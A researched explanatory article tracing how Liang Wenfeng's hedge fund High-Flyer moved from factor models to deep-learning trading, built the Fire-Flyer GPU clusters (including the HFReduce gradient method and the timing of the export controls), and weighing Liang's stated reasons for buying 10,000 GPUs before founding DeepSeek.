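# Liang Wenfeng, High-Flyer and the Fire-Flyer clusters: how a Chinese hedge fund came to finance AGI research

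## From trading models to the first cluster, 2008 to 2020

Liang Wenfeng is a Chinese engineer and fund manager. In 2015 he and friends from university founded High-Flyer (幻方, Huanfang), a hedge fund that trades using computer models. In 2023 he founded DeepSeek, an AI lab whose stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. High-Flyer supplied DeepSeek's first money, staff and computers. By then the fund had built two clusters, which are groups of servers linked by a fast network so they can work on one job. Fire-Flyer I had about 1,100 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most neural networks. Fire-Flyer II, begun in 2021, had about 10,000, which High-Flyer started buying before the United States restricted sales of such chips to China in 2022.

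One of Liang's business partners told the Financial Times that a 10,000-chip cluster had seemed possible only for giants such as ByteDance and Alibaba, according to Ma (2025) in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek, the Chinese AI startup*. High-Flyer, a hedge fund, built up to that size through stock trading, where each change of method required more computing than the one before.

### What makes a fund quantitative

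A hedge fund pools money from wealthy people and institutions and trades with fewer restrictions than an ordinary mutual fund. In a quantitative fund, statistical models and computer programs choose the trades. In a speech at a Chinese fund-industry awards event on 30 August 2019, translated by Geopolitechs, Liang said that a fund is quantitative if a program, rather than a person, makes the investment decisions. Such a firm still employs traders and researchers, he said, but its portfolio manager is "essentially a cluster of servers". He rejected automated order placement as the test because many quantitative firms place orders by hand and many traditional funds use programs to do it. He also rejected quantitative research as the test because nearly every modern investor does some.

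The largest group of Chinese strategies at the time, worth roughly 200 billion yuan by his estimate, picked shares from day to day using past prices and trading volumes. The traditional tool for this was the multi-factor model. A factor is a number that one can compute for every stock, such as its return over the past month, and that has some record of predicting what the stock does next. The model adds the factors up, each with its own weight:

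predicted return = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

In a multi-factor model, researchers think up the factors and a program fits their weights to past data. Liang said that firms hired large teams to find as many factors as they could, and that by 2017 new ones had become very hard to find. After that, he said, AI gradually replaced the multi-factor framework.

### From prices to positions

In a neural network, factors don't have to simply add up. The network takes a list of numbers for each stock, such as the last sixty days of returns and volumes, and passes them through a series of layers. In a common design, the first layer computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs and W and b are weights set by training. The next layer does the same to h, and so on until the last layer produces a single number, the predicted return. Replacing negative values with zero lets the network represent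 relationships that a weighted sum cannot. For example, high trading volume might be a good sign after a fall in price but a bad one after a rise. Deep learning uses networks with many such layers.

Training starts from random weights. The program predicts returns for past dates and computes the average squared error against the actual returns. It uses calculus to find which direction to move each weight to reduce that error. It then moves every weight slightly that way and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. Researchers then test the network on later months left out of training, because stock prices contain many chance patterns and a model with millions of weights can memorise them.

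Another program turns the predictions into trades. It ranks the stocks and buys more of those near the top, within risk limits and after allowing for trading costs, since a predicted gain of 0.05% is worthless if buying and selling costs 0.1%. High-Flyer doesn't describe its models' architecture on its public pages, so this is the textbook method, and the fund's own models may differ.

Almost all the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Each entry in the result can be calculated independently, so a GPU, which has thousands of simple processors on one chip, can calculate many entries at the same time. NVIDIA's DGX-1 server has 40,960 GPU cores on eight chips and 40 cores in its two ordinary processors (NVIDIA, 2017). A GPU core does much less than an ordinary core, so the gain in speed is smaller than the ratio of cores suggests, but it is still large.

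When one server is too slow, engineers usually put a copy of the model on each of many GPUs, give each copy a different slice of the data, and average the corrections after each step. The GPUs must therefore exchange numbers constantly. A slow network leaves expensive chips idle, so engineers build a cluster with fast connections instead of just buying more servers.

### Cameras, Chengdu and the first firms

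Liang came to trading from electronics. He entered Zhejiang University at 17 and took a master's degree in information and communication engineering in 2010, according to Fortune (2025). *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, Yu Lili, 2023), his first public interview, describes him as studying AI there and already convinced that it would change the world, when few people agreed. The Chinese publication Waves (暗涌) ran the interview in May 2023, fifteen years after the period it describes.

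*Algorithm of robust object tracking using PTZ camera* (Liang and Xiang, 2011) presents a way for a camera that can pan, tilt and zoom to follow a moving object in real time. The program maps how much each region of the picture normally fluctuates over a run of frames. It then compares later frames with this map of background noise, using a separate threshold for each region so that a flickering patch does not set off a false alarm. It adjusts the number of frames it uses to the light, the noise and the speed of the motion. The method is statistical signal processing, and the abstract mentions no neural network. Stock prices pose a loosely similar problem, since they contain a weak signal in noise whose level keeps changing, but nothing on record shows that Liang used the camera method in trading.

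High-Flyer says on its website that it first tried fully automated trading with machine learning in 2008 and has gathered price data since then. The company did not exist yet, so the "we" on that page must refer to Liang and his classmates, and the date comes from the firm's later account. Fortune writes that Liang "reportedly" began working on stock-trading algorithms only after his 2010 degree. Both accounts could be true if the earlier work was a student project.

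After graduating, 于 writes, Liang rented a cheap place in Chengdu and tried to apply AI in one field after another without success. A friend who later founded the drone maker DJI wanted him to join a team building flying machines in Shenzhen. Liang confirms the general picture in the interview, saying that his group tried many fields before succeeding in finance.

Liang's first firm dates from 2013. Fortune calls it Jacobi, after the mathematician Carl Jacobi, and describes it as his first solo venture, but other accounts name Xu Jin, a fellow Zhejiang University graduate, as its co-founder. Both the date and the partnership come from secondhand accounts.

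High-Flyer followed in 2015, and the record is firmer from here because an industry body oversees fund managers in China. High-Flyer says the Asset Management Association of China has overseen one of its subsidiaries since 2015 and a second, the Ningbo partnership, since 2016, which explains why some accounts give 2016 as the founding year. The founders had no background in overseas hedge funds. 于 calls High-Flyer the only exception among China's top quantitative funds, whose founding teams had nearly all worked for American or European firms.

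### The switch to deep learning

According to High-Flyer's own timeline, the company first traded live on a stock position produced by a deep-learning model on 21 October 2016, using GPUs for the calculation. Until then it had relied mainly on linear models and older kinds of machine learning, run mostly on CPUs. The timeline continues past the opening of Fire-Flyer II, so it too is a later record, and outsiders cannot check which model produced a private fund's trade.

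The timing is at least plausible, because High-Flyer was early but its industry was moving in the same direction. Less than three weeks later, speakers at a trading-technology conference in New York credited GPUs, cloud computing and new kinds of data with a surge of interest in machine learning among quantitative traders, according to Markets Media's *AI Pushes Quants in New Directions* (2016).

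The wider conversion to AI took about a year. High-Flyer says that by the end of 2017, AI models did the calculations for almost all its quantitative strategies. Elsewhere on its website, the company says deep learning was "fully implemented" that year. The first claim is safer, because Liang said in his 2019 speech that High-Flyer's products by then included models based on company fundamentals, for which the firm had so far applied "only traditional methods". AI had taken over the price-and-volume trading at the core of the business, but apparently not some of the newer parts.

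The same speech helps explain why the fund could not stop there. Liang claimed that quantitative funds' capability doubled about every 18 months, but their average results hardly changed because the market grew more efficient as they improved. By his account, strategies that had worked stopped working, so a fund had to keep producing better models just to maintain its returns. He was speaking to prospective investors and had reason to make the technology sound formidable, but he said this in 2019, before anyone was asking him to justify 10,000 GPUs.

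High-Flyer soon ran short of computing power as its models grew more complex. In its timeline, the company places this bottleneck between the 2017 conversion and the first cluster, and describes two problems. Some models had become too demanding to train on a single machine, and there was more training to do than the available machines could handle. Extra servers would have eased the backlog, but training a model too big for one machine required servers that could work together.

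In 2019 the firm registered a separate company for this work, Hangzhou High-Flyer AI Fundamental Research, usually called High-Flyer AI. Its stated purpose was research on AI algorithms and their basic applications, with no mention of trading. In practice, its hardware and software team built the computer the fund needed.

### Fire-Flyer I

Fire-Flyer I (萤火一号, also translated "Firefly I") is usually described as a 2019 cluster of 1,100 GPUs that cost 200 million yuan. 于 describes it this way, and Liang says in the interview that he had 1,000 cards in 2019. High-Flyer's own timeline divides the project into two stages. According to the 2019 entry, the AI team was developing a cluster with 500 GPUs and network links of 200 gigabits per second. In the next entry, which is for 2020 judging by the order of the timeline, High-Flyer reports a total investment of about 200 million yuan and 1,100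 accelerator cards that went into use that year.

A first version probably ran in 2019 and more than doubled in size in 2020, and later accounts probably merged the two. High-Flyer also reports retiring the cluster after 18 months of operation, in the same entry as the construction of Fire-Flyer II in 2021. Counting back 18 months from 2021 gives a start between mid-2019 and mid-2020, which is consistent with either year. The 2023 interview is the only source for a full-size Fire-Flyer I in 2019.

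Little else about the hardware is public. The investment works out at around 180,000 yuan per card, which presumably includes servers, storage and networking, though High-Flyer does not give a breakdown. It does not name the GPU model either, but Nvidia released the A100, the chip in Fire-Flyer II, only in 2020, so the first 500 cards must have been from an older generation. At full speed, a link of 200 gigabits per second carries 25 gigabytes each second. A neural network with a billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes, so one link could transmit a correction for every weight in under a tenth of a second. Many well-known models of the time had fewer than a billion weights.

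Sources differ slightly on the cluster's purpose. High-Flyer says it supported AI research, while *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*, a WIRED article, describes the Fire-Flyer machines as analysing financial data. Both can be true, since the fund's research consisted largely of training models on market data, but neither source specifies how much of the cluster's work was for trading. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a DeepSeek engineering paper that Liang co-authored, mentions "Fire-Flyer 1 experiments" as one basis for the second cluster's design but does not describe them.

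Liang told Yu that High-Flyer went from a single card to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. The 2015 figure is his recollection. If it is right, the firm did a good deal of experimenting before its first live deep-learning trade. High-Flyer kept its machines in a commercial data centre until it had a few hundred cards. Beyond that, he said, commercial data centres could not meet its requirements, so it built its own server room.

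He did not list the requirements, but they probably included electricity and cooling. Nvidia's DGX-1 of 2017 draws up to 3,200 watts for eight GPUs. If High-Flyer's servers were similar, 1,100 cards would have needed about 440 kilowatts before cooling. The cards would also have had to sit close enough together to be connected by short, fast cables. A landlord with racks meant for ordinary web servers would have struggled to provide that much power and cooling in so small a space.

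High-Flyer housed its own GPUs instead of renting them from a cloud company. An and colleagues argue against renting on cost, because about two years of cloud fees can equal the price of an entire dedicated cluster. Fire-Flyer I was in service for 18 months, so by that estimate it did not last long enough to pay for itself. The estimate does not include resale, however, and Liang said in 2023 that old cards had fetched good prices second-hand, without saying which cards he meant. Suitable cloud capacity also may not have been available. According to Liang, some Chinese cloud companies built the infrastructure for large training jobs only around 2022, when makers of self-driving cars began to ask and pay for it.

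## Fire-Flyer II: the engineering record and the chip count

High-Flyer's second cluster had about nine times as many GPUs as its first. The main record of it is DeepSeek's August 2024 engineering paper, in which An and colleagues describe a machine with 10,000 A100s. They used the cheaper of the chip's two versions and wrote their own software to make up for what it lacked.

Nvidia sold the A100 as an SXM module and as a PCIe card. SXM modules sit on a special board, where fast connections called NVLink join all eight GPUs in a server. Nvidia's DGX-A100 server uses these modules. High-Flyer bought the PCIe cards, which plug into the standard expansion slots of an ordinary server and run somewhat slower.

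### Servers, switches and storage

Each Fire-Flyer II server holds eight A100 GPUs with 40 gigabytes of memory each, two AMD processors and one 200-gigabit-per-second network card. About 1,250 of these servers hold the 10,000 GPUs. A DGX-A100 server has nine network cards of the same speed, so each GPU can have its own, while in Fire-Flyer II eight GPUs share one. An and colleagues say one card per server was enough for their training jobs, and it made the network far cheaper because each card needs a switch port. Their GPU servers need about 1,250 ports, while the same number of DGX servers would need 10,000.

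High-Flyer arranged its 40-port switches in two layers. Each lower switch uses 20 ports for servers and one port for each of the 20 upper switches. Each upper switch can connect to 40 lower switches, so the network serves 40 × 20 = 800 machines.

A two-layer network with 800 ports is too small for 1,250 servers, and the usual remedy is a third layer of switches. High-Flyer instead built two 800-port networks, put about 600 GPU servers on each, and joined the two zones with a few links. The scheduling software lets only one job at a time span both zones, and arranges it so that only one pair of servers exchanges data between them. This design needs 122 switches, while a comparable three-layer network would need 200.

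The remaining ports serve storage. High-Flyer installed 180 storage servers, each with 16 solid-state drives and two network cards, one for each zone, so that all the GPUs can read the same files. Together the servers deliver eight terabytes per second. Putting storage on the training network avoids the need for a second set of switches, but a burst of file traffic can delay a training job. An and colleagues gave each kind of traffic its own lane on the network and fixed the routes in advance. They also switched off the standard congestion control because they found no setting that suited both training and storage. In their file system, a storage server must request permission before sending anything, which keeps dozens of replies from arriving at one machine at the same time.

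An and colleagues compare the result with a cluster that has the same number of GPUs in DGX-A100 servers. They give prices in relative units rather than in a currency.

| | Fire-Flyer II | DGX-A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory per server | 512 GB | 2,048 GB |
| Network cards per server | 1 | 9 |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication, per GPU | 220 trillion operations/s | 263 trillion operations/s |
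| Power per server | 2,500 W | 4,200 W |
| Switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Price of network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

On matrix multiplication, a Fire-Flyer II server reaches about 83% of the speed of a DGX-A100 for 60% of the price, so the same money buys 1.38 times as much computing (0.83/0.60). Savings on the network bring the cost of the complete cluster down to about half that of its DGX equivalent, which raises the ratio to roughly 1.65. The cluster draws just over 3 megawatts, including switches and storage, while the DGX servers alone would draw 5.25 megawatts.

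These are the builders' own figures, and they favour the design somewhat. Matrix multiplication runs inside a single GPU, so the 83% leaves out the time GPUs spend waiting for one another, which is where a shared network card reduces performance most. The price also excludes the cost of the several dozen developers who wrote the software, though An and colleagues put this at only a fraction of the hardware cost.

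### Adding gradients on the processor

After each training step, the GPUs must add up their gradients, the corrections from each copy of the model. Nvidia's standard library for this, NCCL, can pass the gradients around a ring in which each GPU adds its own and sends the sum on. With n GPUs, An and colleagues count 2n − 1 transmissions for each unit of data, so each GPU's PCIe connection carries (2n − 1)/n units. For 16 GPUs, or two servers, that is 31/16 = 1.94. Textbooks usually count 2n − 2 transmissions, which gives 1.88 and hardly changes the comparison.

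High-Flyer's replacement, HFReduce, moves the addition to the server's CPU. Each GPU copies its gradients into main memory, and the CPU adds the eight sets. The servers then exchange only these sums, combining them along a tree of connections, and each CPU copies the total back to its GPUs. Every unit of data leaves the GPU once and returns once, which An and colleagues count as one unit of two-way traffic, compared with 1.94 for NCCL. The GPUs can also keep computing meanwhile, whereas NCCL uses part of each GPU for the addition.

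An and colleagues timed HFReduce and NCCL on 16 to 1,440 GPUs. HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second between servers, while NCCL moved 1.6 to 4.8. At eight gigabytes per second, transferring the two gigabytes of gradients from a billion-weight model takes about a quarter of a second.

Lower traffic explains only part of the difference. High-Flyer's AMD processors lack a feature that speeds up direct transfers between a GPU and a network card, so NCCL ran unusually slowly on these servers. HFReduce made up for this weakness in the cheap hardware, and a DGX owner would have gained much less from it. HFReduce also reads or writes main memory 24 times for each unit of data. Since that memory handles 320 gigabytes per second, HFReduce could never exceed 320/24 = 13.3 gigabytes per second. It stayed well below that because two of the eight GPUs share one connection to the processor.

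High-Flyer was using the technique long before the paper. Its blog post *开始使用 hfai*, dated 26 April 2022, describes a tool called hfreduce that adds gradients on the CPU.

### How far the tests go

HFReduce helps most with models that produce large gradients for relatively little computation. On VGG16, an image-recognition network from 2014, it halved the training time compared with a standard setup using NCCL.

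An and colleagues later tested the training of a language model, DeepSeekMoE-16B, which has 16 billion weights but uses only some of them for each piece of text. Going from 40 GPUs to 640 cut the time per training step from 79.6 seconds to 6.5. With 16 times as many GPUs, training ran 12.2 times as fast, an efficiency of 76%. At 320 GPUs the efficiency was still 93%, so most of the loss came with the last doubling.

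They also tested Meta's LLaMA-13B and report 91% efficiency when scaling from 64 to 512 GPUs. Their own step times, 64.1 and 9.7 seconds, give 82%. The cluster scaled reasonably well in both cases, but even the 1,440-GPU test of HFReduce used only about a seventh of it. An and colleagues say one job could run efficiently across all the servers, but they report no training run of that size.

### Sized for small models

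The designers had smaller models in mind. An and colleagues write that PCIe cards were sufficient for the cluster they built in 2021, when popular models such as ResNet, for recognising images, and BERT, for processing text, had fewer than a billion weights.

The reason is that training, in a common setup, takes about 16 bytes of GPU memory per weight to hold the weight, its gradient and some running averages. A model with a billion weights needs 16 gigabytes, so each 40-gigabyte GPU can hold a complete copy and the GPUs need to exchange only gradients. A model with 13 billion weights needs more than 200 gigabytes, so engineers must spread it over at least six cards. One way is to split every layer between cards, which must then exchange partial results in the middle of each layer. That requires much faster links than a PCIe slot provides.

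High-Flyer initially left out NVLink to save money and keep the machine stable. When it turned to large language models, it added NVLink bridges, which connect two neighbouring cards at 600 gigabytes per second, whereas a DGX-A100 connects all eight of its GPUs at that speed. The bridges also brought new faults. In about a year of records, NVLink errors made up 5,521 of the cluster's 12,970 GPU errors, or 43%.

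An and colleagues say they had left room for the bridges in the original design and added them "as expected". This is only weak evidence of a plan for language models as early as 2021, because Nvidia put bridge connectors on its A100 PCIe cards as standard, so leaving room for the bridges cost little. An and colleagues were also writing three years later, when DeepSeek was already known for its language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had appeared in 2020 with 175 billion weights, and a firm buying 10,000 GPUs mainly to train models like that would have had good reason to pay for the bridges at the start.

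The design doesn't clearly point to trading either, since none of the models in the paper is financial. High-Flyer says on its website that its quantitative researchers use Fire-Flyer II, and the machine would have suited market models of modest size. In the April 2022 post, High-Flyer also invited readers to apply for accounts on the machine and offered sample code for ResNet.

All this fits a shared research computer on which many people trained fairly small models. The scheduler can interrupt a job, save its progress and give the servers to another user. An and colleagues say they wanted so many GPUs partly because they needed to train several models at once.

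By late 2022 High-Flyer was also preparing for larger models. *haiscale* (小杞, 2022), a company blog post of 6 December, presents tools for splitting one model across many GPUs and reports tests of them on GPT-2 Medium, a language model with roughly 350 million weights. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier, so High-Flyer must have begun this work before the boom that followed.

### The purchase and the export controls

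On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that, effective immediately, it would need a licence to export the A100 and its successor, the H100, to China. The date comes from Nvidia's filing, as quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). The requirement also covered complete systems such as the DGX, and the government's stated concern was military use, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Imposes New License Requirement For Future Export Of Some Chips* (2022).

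According to a later filing, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*, Nvidia could make the exports it needed to support American customers of the A100 until 1 March 2023. Chinese buyers still needed a licence.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued a general export rule with thresholds for a chip's computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips. The A100 met both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and later the H800, versions with slower links, which it could sell in China until the department tightened the rule in October 2023. The original Fire-Flyer II servers had not used the fast links. The controls applied to new exports, so High-Flyer could keep using the cards it had.

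Several accounts place the purchase in 2021. Ma writes that Liang started buying thousands of Nvidia chips that year. The journalist Eduardo Baptista, working from the company's website and WeChat posts, says the first cluster went into operation in 2020 and High-Flyer completed the second a year later. He says both clusters used only A100s, but the 500 GPUs that High-Flyer dates to 2019 predate that chip.

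An and colleagues thank staff in their acknowledgements for "four years of design, construction, and operation", which puts the start of the design around 2020. Liang told Yu that High-Flyer had begun testing and planning for the new card very early. High-Flyer's purchase of the 40-gigabyte PCIe card is also consistent with an early start, since Nvidia released an 80-gigabyte version in June 2021, though the older card remained on sale.

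The April 2022 blog post is the best evidence because High-Flyer published it four months before the licence requirement, so it could not have been written to fit later events. It shows that the cluster was running and open to applicants, but not how many cards it had. No public invoice or delivery record shows when the last of the 10,000 cards arrived, so the claim that they all came before the controls rests on High-Flyer's and DeepSeek's own accounts. The claim is very likely true, since the company had been operating the cluster for months and had good reason to fill it while it could buy freely.

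There is no evidence that High-Flyer foresaw the ban. When Yu credited him with foresight for stockpiling GPUs, Liang replied that the number had grown gradually, and he didn't mention export controls. A hedge fund had little reason to expect to be cut off, though a careful buyer might have worried. Earlier US measures had targeted organisations with suspected military or state ties. The United States had already cut Huawei off from advanced chips, and in April 2021 it put seven Chinese supercomputing organisations on a trade blacklist.

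The design is weak evidence on this point. Cheap PCIe cards would have suited a firm that wanted as many GPUs as possible before a ban, but leaving out the links suggests the firm was buying for its current needs and expected to be able to buy more later.

### Later counts

In May 2023, Yu cited a Chinese business publication that counted no more than five companies in China with over 10,000 GPUs, including High-Flyer. Later estimates involve newer chips, so they can't be compared directly with the 10,000 A100s.

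The largest estimate comes from Dylan Patel, an American chip analyst. The English introduction to Yu's second interview with Liang, written in late 2024, gives Patel's "best guess" that DeepSeek had upwards of 50,000 GPUs from Hopper, the Nvidia generation after the A100. The introduction describes this as "orders of magnitude" more computing power than the A100s provided. That is an overstatement, because the H100, a Hopper chip, has only about 3.2 times the A100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so 50,000 H100s would have about 16 times the computing power of Fire-Flyer II. Hopper also includes the H20, which Nvidia slowed down to less than half the A100's peak speed to comply with the export rules. If all 50,000 were H20s, the total would be only about 2.4 times Fire-Flyer II. The introduction does not break the guess down by model or explain how Patel reached it.

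DeepSeek itself has disclosed much less. In its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model, the company describes training on 2,048 H800s. That figure covers one training run, so it is only a minimum for what the company had.

The newest total comes from the leaked, machine-made transcript of an investor meeting on 20 May 2026. DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. In it, Liang says the company has about 20,000 "H-equivalents", most of which had arrived in the previous month or two, with many more Nvidia machines on the way. He does not define the unit. If it means the computing power of an H100, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100s' worth until early 2026. That would rule out 50,000 H100s in 2024, unless the company had since lost access to most of them, but not 50,000 H20s, which equal about 7,500 H100s by peak speed. The 10,000 A100s equal about 3,200 H100s by the same measure,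 and it is unclear whether Liang's total includes them. He also had some reason to count low, because he was telling investors that a shortage of chips was DeepSeek's main handicap.

According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a commentary on the leaked minutes from August 2026, Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 processors. In the transcript, Liang equated them to only about 4,000 of Nvidia's recent B-series chips. He said the big Chinese internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", in ChinaTalk's translation. The remark suggests that DeepSeek could get Nvidia hardware outside the US rules, but Liang did not say how much.

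## Liang's account of his motives, and how far it holds

In the 2023 interview, Liang gave his reasons for the hedge fund's purchase of 10,000 GPUs, which the engineering record doesn't explain. He was speaking about two years after High-Flyer began Fire-Flyer II and six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He said that many people suspected a secret business logic behind the purchase, but that the main reason was curiosity about the limits of what AI could do.

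### The argument in the 2023 interview

Liang said High-Flyer had expanded gradually from a single card to 10,000. Trading could not explain the growth, he argued, because a fund that only traded would need just a few cards. He said AI research had shown that computing power mattered, and that researchers who finish a small experiment always want to run a larger one, so High-Flyer deliberately installed as much computing power as it could.

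Liang named two pieces of research, AlexNet and GPT-3. AlexNet was a neural network for recognising images. In a 2012 competition, its five best guesses missed the right label about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. Liang said this shocked insiders, while outsiders weren't shocked until ChatGPT. For GPT-3, OpenAI kept most of the design of its previous model but made it more than 100 times larger. Liang said the result made it clear that progress would take a lot of computing. He said that when High-Flyer invested in Fire-Flyer II a year later, most people still could not understand it.

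These premises are not enough to support Liang's account. Buying more GPUs every few years is consistent with curiosity, but also with an arms race between rival funds. AlexNet needed only two gaming cards for training, so it was a reason to buy GPUs but hardly 10,000 of them. GPT-3 came out after High-Flyer had started on Fire-Flyer I, so it can help explain only the second cluster. The last step was not very gradual either. It was a roughly tenfold increase over about two years, and someone at High-Flyer had to approve the cost of around a billion yuan.

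When 于 objected that the cluster burned money, Liang compared it to a family buying a piano. The family can afford one and has people eager to play it. On this view the cluster is more like a household purchase than an investment, and it doesn't have to earn back its price. The comparison explains why a rich firm with keen researchers would buy some GPUs, but not why it would buy so many.

Liang wanted to test a specific conjecture, that human thought may be a language process and that people who believe they are thinking are really "weaving language" in their heads. If so, a program that learned to continue text well enough would have to learn to think, and AGI could develop from language models.

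Some stroke patients who have lost nearly all their language can still do arithmetic and play chess, which counts against Liang's conjecture that human thought is based on language. Language models could lead to AGI even if human thought works differently. The conjecture explains why Liang founded DeepSeek better than why he built Fire-Flyer II, because nothing on record shows that he held it in 2021.

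### An edge in trading

Liang's claim that trading needs only a few cards is the hardest to accept. According to High-Flyer's own timeline, its trading models ran short of computing power before it built Fire-Flyer I. Liang may have meant running finished models, which takes far less computing power than training them.

He added that High-Flyer did a lot of research outside investing, but his examples were mostly about markets. The researchers wanted to know what kind of model could describe the entire financial market, whether a simpler description existed, and what the limits of each approach were. Only his last example, whether the methods would apply more broadly, went beyond finance. A trading firm could have funded nearly all of this as ordinary research.

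The 2019 speech that Geopolitechs translated shows why a fund would pay for such research. Liang said that High-Flyer saw its competitors' results every week and that clients phoned right away when it fell behind. But the costs he discussed were for staff. He said each model needed its own team, and he estimated that matching the staff of AQR, an American fund that trades on company fundamentals, would cost more than 1 billion yuan a year. He didn't mention AGI or a need for thousands of GPUs.

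High-Flyer promoted its use of AI in trading. Its chief executive, Lu Zhengzhe, spoke in 2020 about an investment model that relied fully on AI, according to Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*. On its website, High-Flyer lists the Fire-Flyer platform among the fund's strengths, directly after its record in AI trading.

Trading probably explains most of why High-Flyer built Fire-Flyer I. It explains the second cluster less well, because in April 2022 High-Flyer invited outsiders to apply for time on that machine. A fund whose own traders needed every card would not have done so.

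The firm's public code also supports Liang's account of its research outside finance. High-Flyer AI's most popular project reproduces FourCastNet and GraphCast, two weather-forecasting models from other organisations. Another implements CLIP-GEN, a method for training an image generator without written captions. Weather forecasts have some value to commodity traders, but a fund seeking a trading advantage from them would be unlikely to publish the code.

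These projects were small compared with the cluster, however. The instructions for the two weather models specify 96 and 256 A100s, or about 1% and 2.6% of Fire-Flyer II. High-Flyer trained the published versions on data running to December 2022, so it released them after ChatGPT. Much of the remaining code consists of tools for running the cluster. The published work shows real interest in AI beyond trading, but it includes no experiment that needed anything close to 10,000 cards.

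### Publicity and resale value

Yu also told Liang that some people thought a quantitative fund's talk of AI was hype to help its other business. He replied that the fund no longer raised much money from the public. That answers the charge as far as new clients go, and a billion yuan would have been far too much to spend on advertising. He also suggested a way to tell believers from speculators. He said believers were there before the boom and will be there after it, and they buy cards in bulk or sign long contracts. High-Flyer passes the first half of that test and its purchase passes the second, though Liang chose a test his own firm would pass.

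Besides clients, Liang had recruits and possible funders to impress. DeepSeek had been hiring since late 2022 and still needed staff, and Liang said in the interview that he was talking to possible funders. He also said he looked for curious people who came for the chance to do research. High-Flyer makes a similar offer on an undated recruitment page, promising AI scientists "little or no constraints on computing resources" on Fire-Flyer II. In May 2023, curiosity was both his explanation for the cluster and his pitch to recruits. He may well have been sincere, but he had a reason in 2023 to remember his 2021 motives that way.

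Resale value is a more serious alternative explanation, because Liang partly agreed with it. Yu suggested that GPUs lose about 20% of their value each year, which would leave roughly half after three years. Liang had not calculated the figure exactly but thought the loss was smaller, and he called Nvidia's cards "hard currency".

Later prices supported what Liang had said. *实验物理垃圾佬的高性能 GPU 集群* (武, 2025), a slide presentation on building a cheap GPU cluster for physics, quotes a letter from a teacher who complains that Nvidia cards have become an investment product. According to the letter, quantitative finance groups had bid the price of second-hand A100s up to 200,000 yuan each in November, though it doesn't give the year or the version of the card. Fire-Flyer II cost about 100,000 yuan per card, including servers and network, so at that price High-Flyer could have sold the cards for about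 twice what it paid for the whole machine.

But the export controls and the AI boom did much to push up the cards' prices, and High-Flyer could not have counted on either in 2021. It also kept the cards rather than selling them. Liang had reason to expect that undoing a mistake would cost little. This probably made the purchase easier to approve without being the reason for it.

### A planned bet on large models

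Liang's remark about GPT-3 raises the possibility that High-Flyer was planning something like DeepSeek all along. A rough calculation shows that the cluster was big enough. Training takes about six operations per weight for each word or word fragment that the model reads. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion fragments:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ operations

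An A100 can perform 220 trillion operations per second, so 10,000 of them could perform 2.2 × 10¹⁸. If the cards achieved a third of that in practice, the training would take about five days, or about seven weeks with only 1,000 cards.

High-Flyer therefore had more than enough computing power to train a model like GPT-3, and a firm set on building one could have managed with far fewer cards. But the cluster at first lacked suitable connections between the cards, because High-Flyer had designed it for much smaller models. So the firm probably had no detailed plan for large language models in 2021, though Liang could still have bought the cards expecting in a general way that bigger models were coming.

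The software suggests a later date. In the blog post of 6 December 2022, 小杞 also gives advice on pipeline training for models as large as GPT-3. In pipeline training, engineers split a model into consecutive blocks of layers and put each block on a different GPU. GPUs late in the chain wait for the first results to reach them, and GPUs early in the chain wait for corrections to come back. For very large models, 小杞 recommends using smaller blocks and giving each GPU several of them, which shortens the waiting but requires more messages between GPUs.

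High-Flyer's engineers had thus worked through the problem of GPT-3-size models by the end of 2022. In a post ten days later, High-Flyer wrote that many researchers and developers had asked to try its wider toolkit. Neither post mentions AGI, and the second sounds more like a company offering a general research platform than one hiding a language-model project.

High-Flyer made that goal public in 2023, when it promised, in an announcement quoted by Baptista, to set up an independent research group and "explore the essence of AGI". Liang says the hiring for the group took place in the months after ChatGPT became popular. He most likely bought the computing power on a loose conviction that AI would need it, and settled on large language models later.

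### What others remember

The business partner who spoke to the Financial Times partly supports Liang's account. As Ma relays it, the partner met "this very nerdy guy with a terrible hairstyle" who wanted 10,000 chips to train his own models. Liang could not explain his vision beyond saying that he wanted to build it and it would change the game. Acquaintances thought the project was an odd hobby.

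If Liang had worked out a business plan, he would have had more to say. But the partner's recollection is hard to reconcile with Liang's claim that the number grew gradually, because in it he announces 10,000 as a target before reaching it. And if he expected to change the game, he wanted more than to satisfy his curiosity. The partner is anonymous, and the account does not date the meeting. It appeared in January 2025, when DeepSeek's success had made the story of the underrated nerd appealing, and the partner may have added the figure of 10,000 to the memory later.

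Other acquaintances point to a different ambition. Fortune reports that colleagues told the Wall Street Journal Liang did not care about wealth or fame, while peers recalled that he wanted the respect of the American-dominated technology world. Curiosity doesn't easily explain that wish, but the wish is consistent with what Liang said in his second interview with Waves, in July 2024, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. He said that China should contribute to innovation instead of living off other countries' work, and that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever. But he also said that innovation requires curiosity and a desire to create.

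In the 2023 interview, Liang did not give national progress as a reason for the cluster. By 2024, American export controls had made Chinese AI a political subject, and DeepSeek had just started a price war with China's largest technology companies. The motive he described that year may therefore have grown since the 2023 interview, or he may have held it earlier and not mentioned it.

### The 2026 retelling

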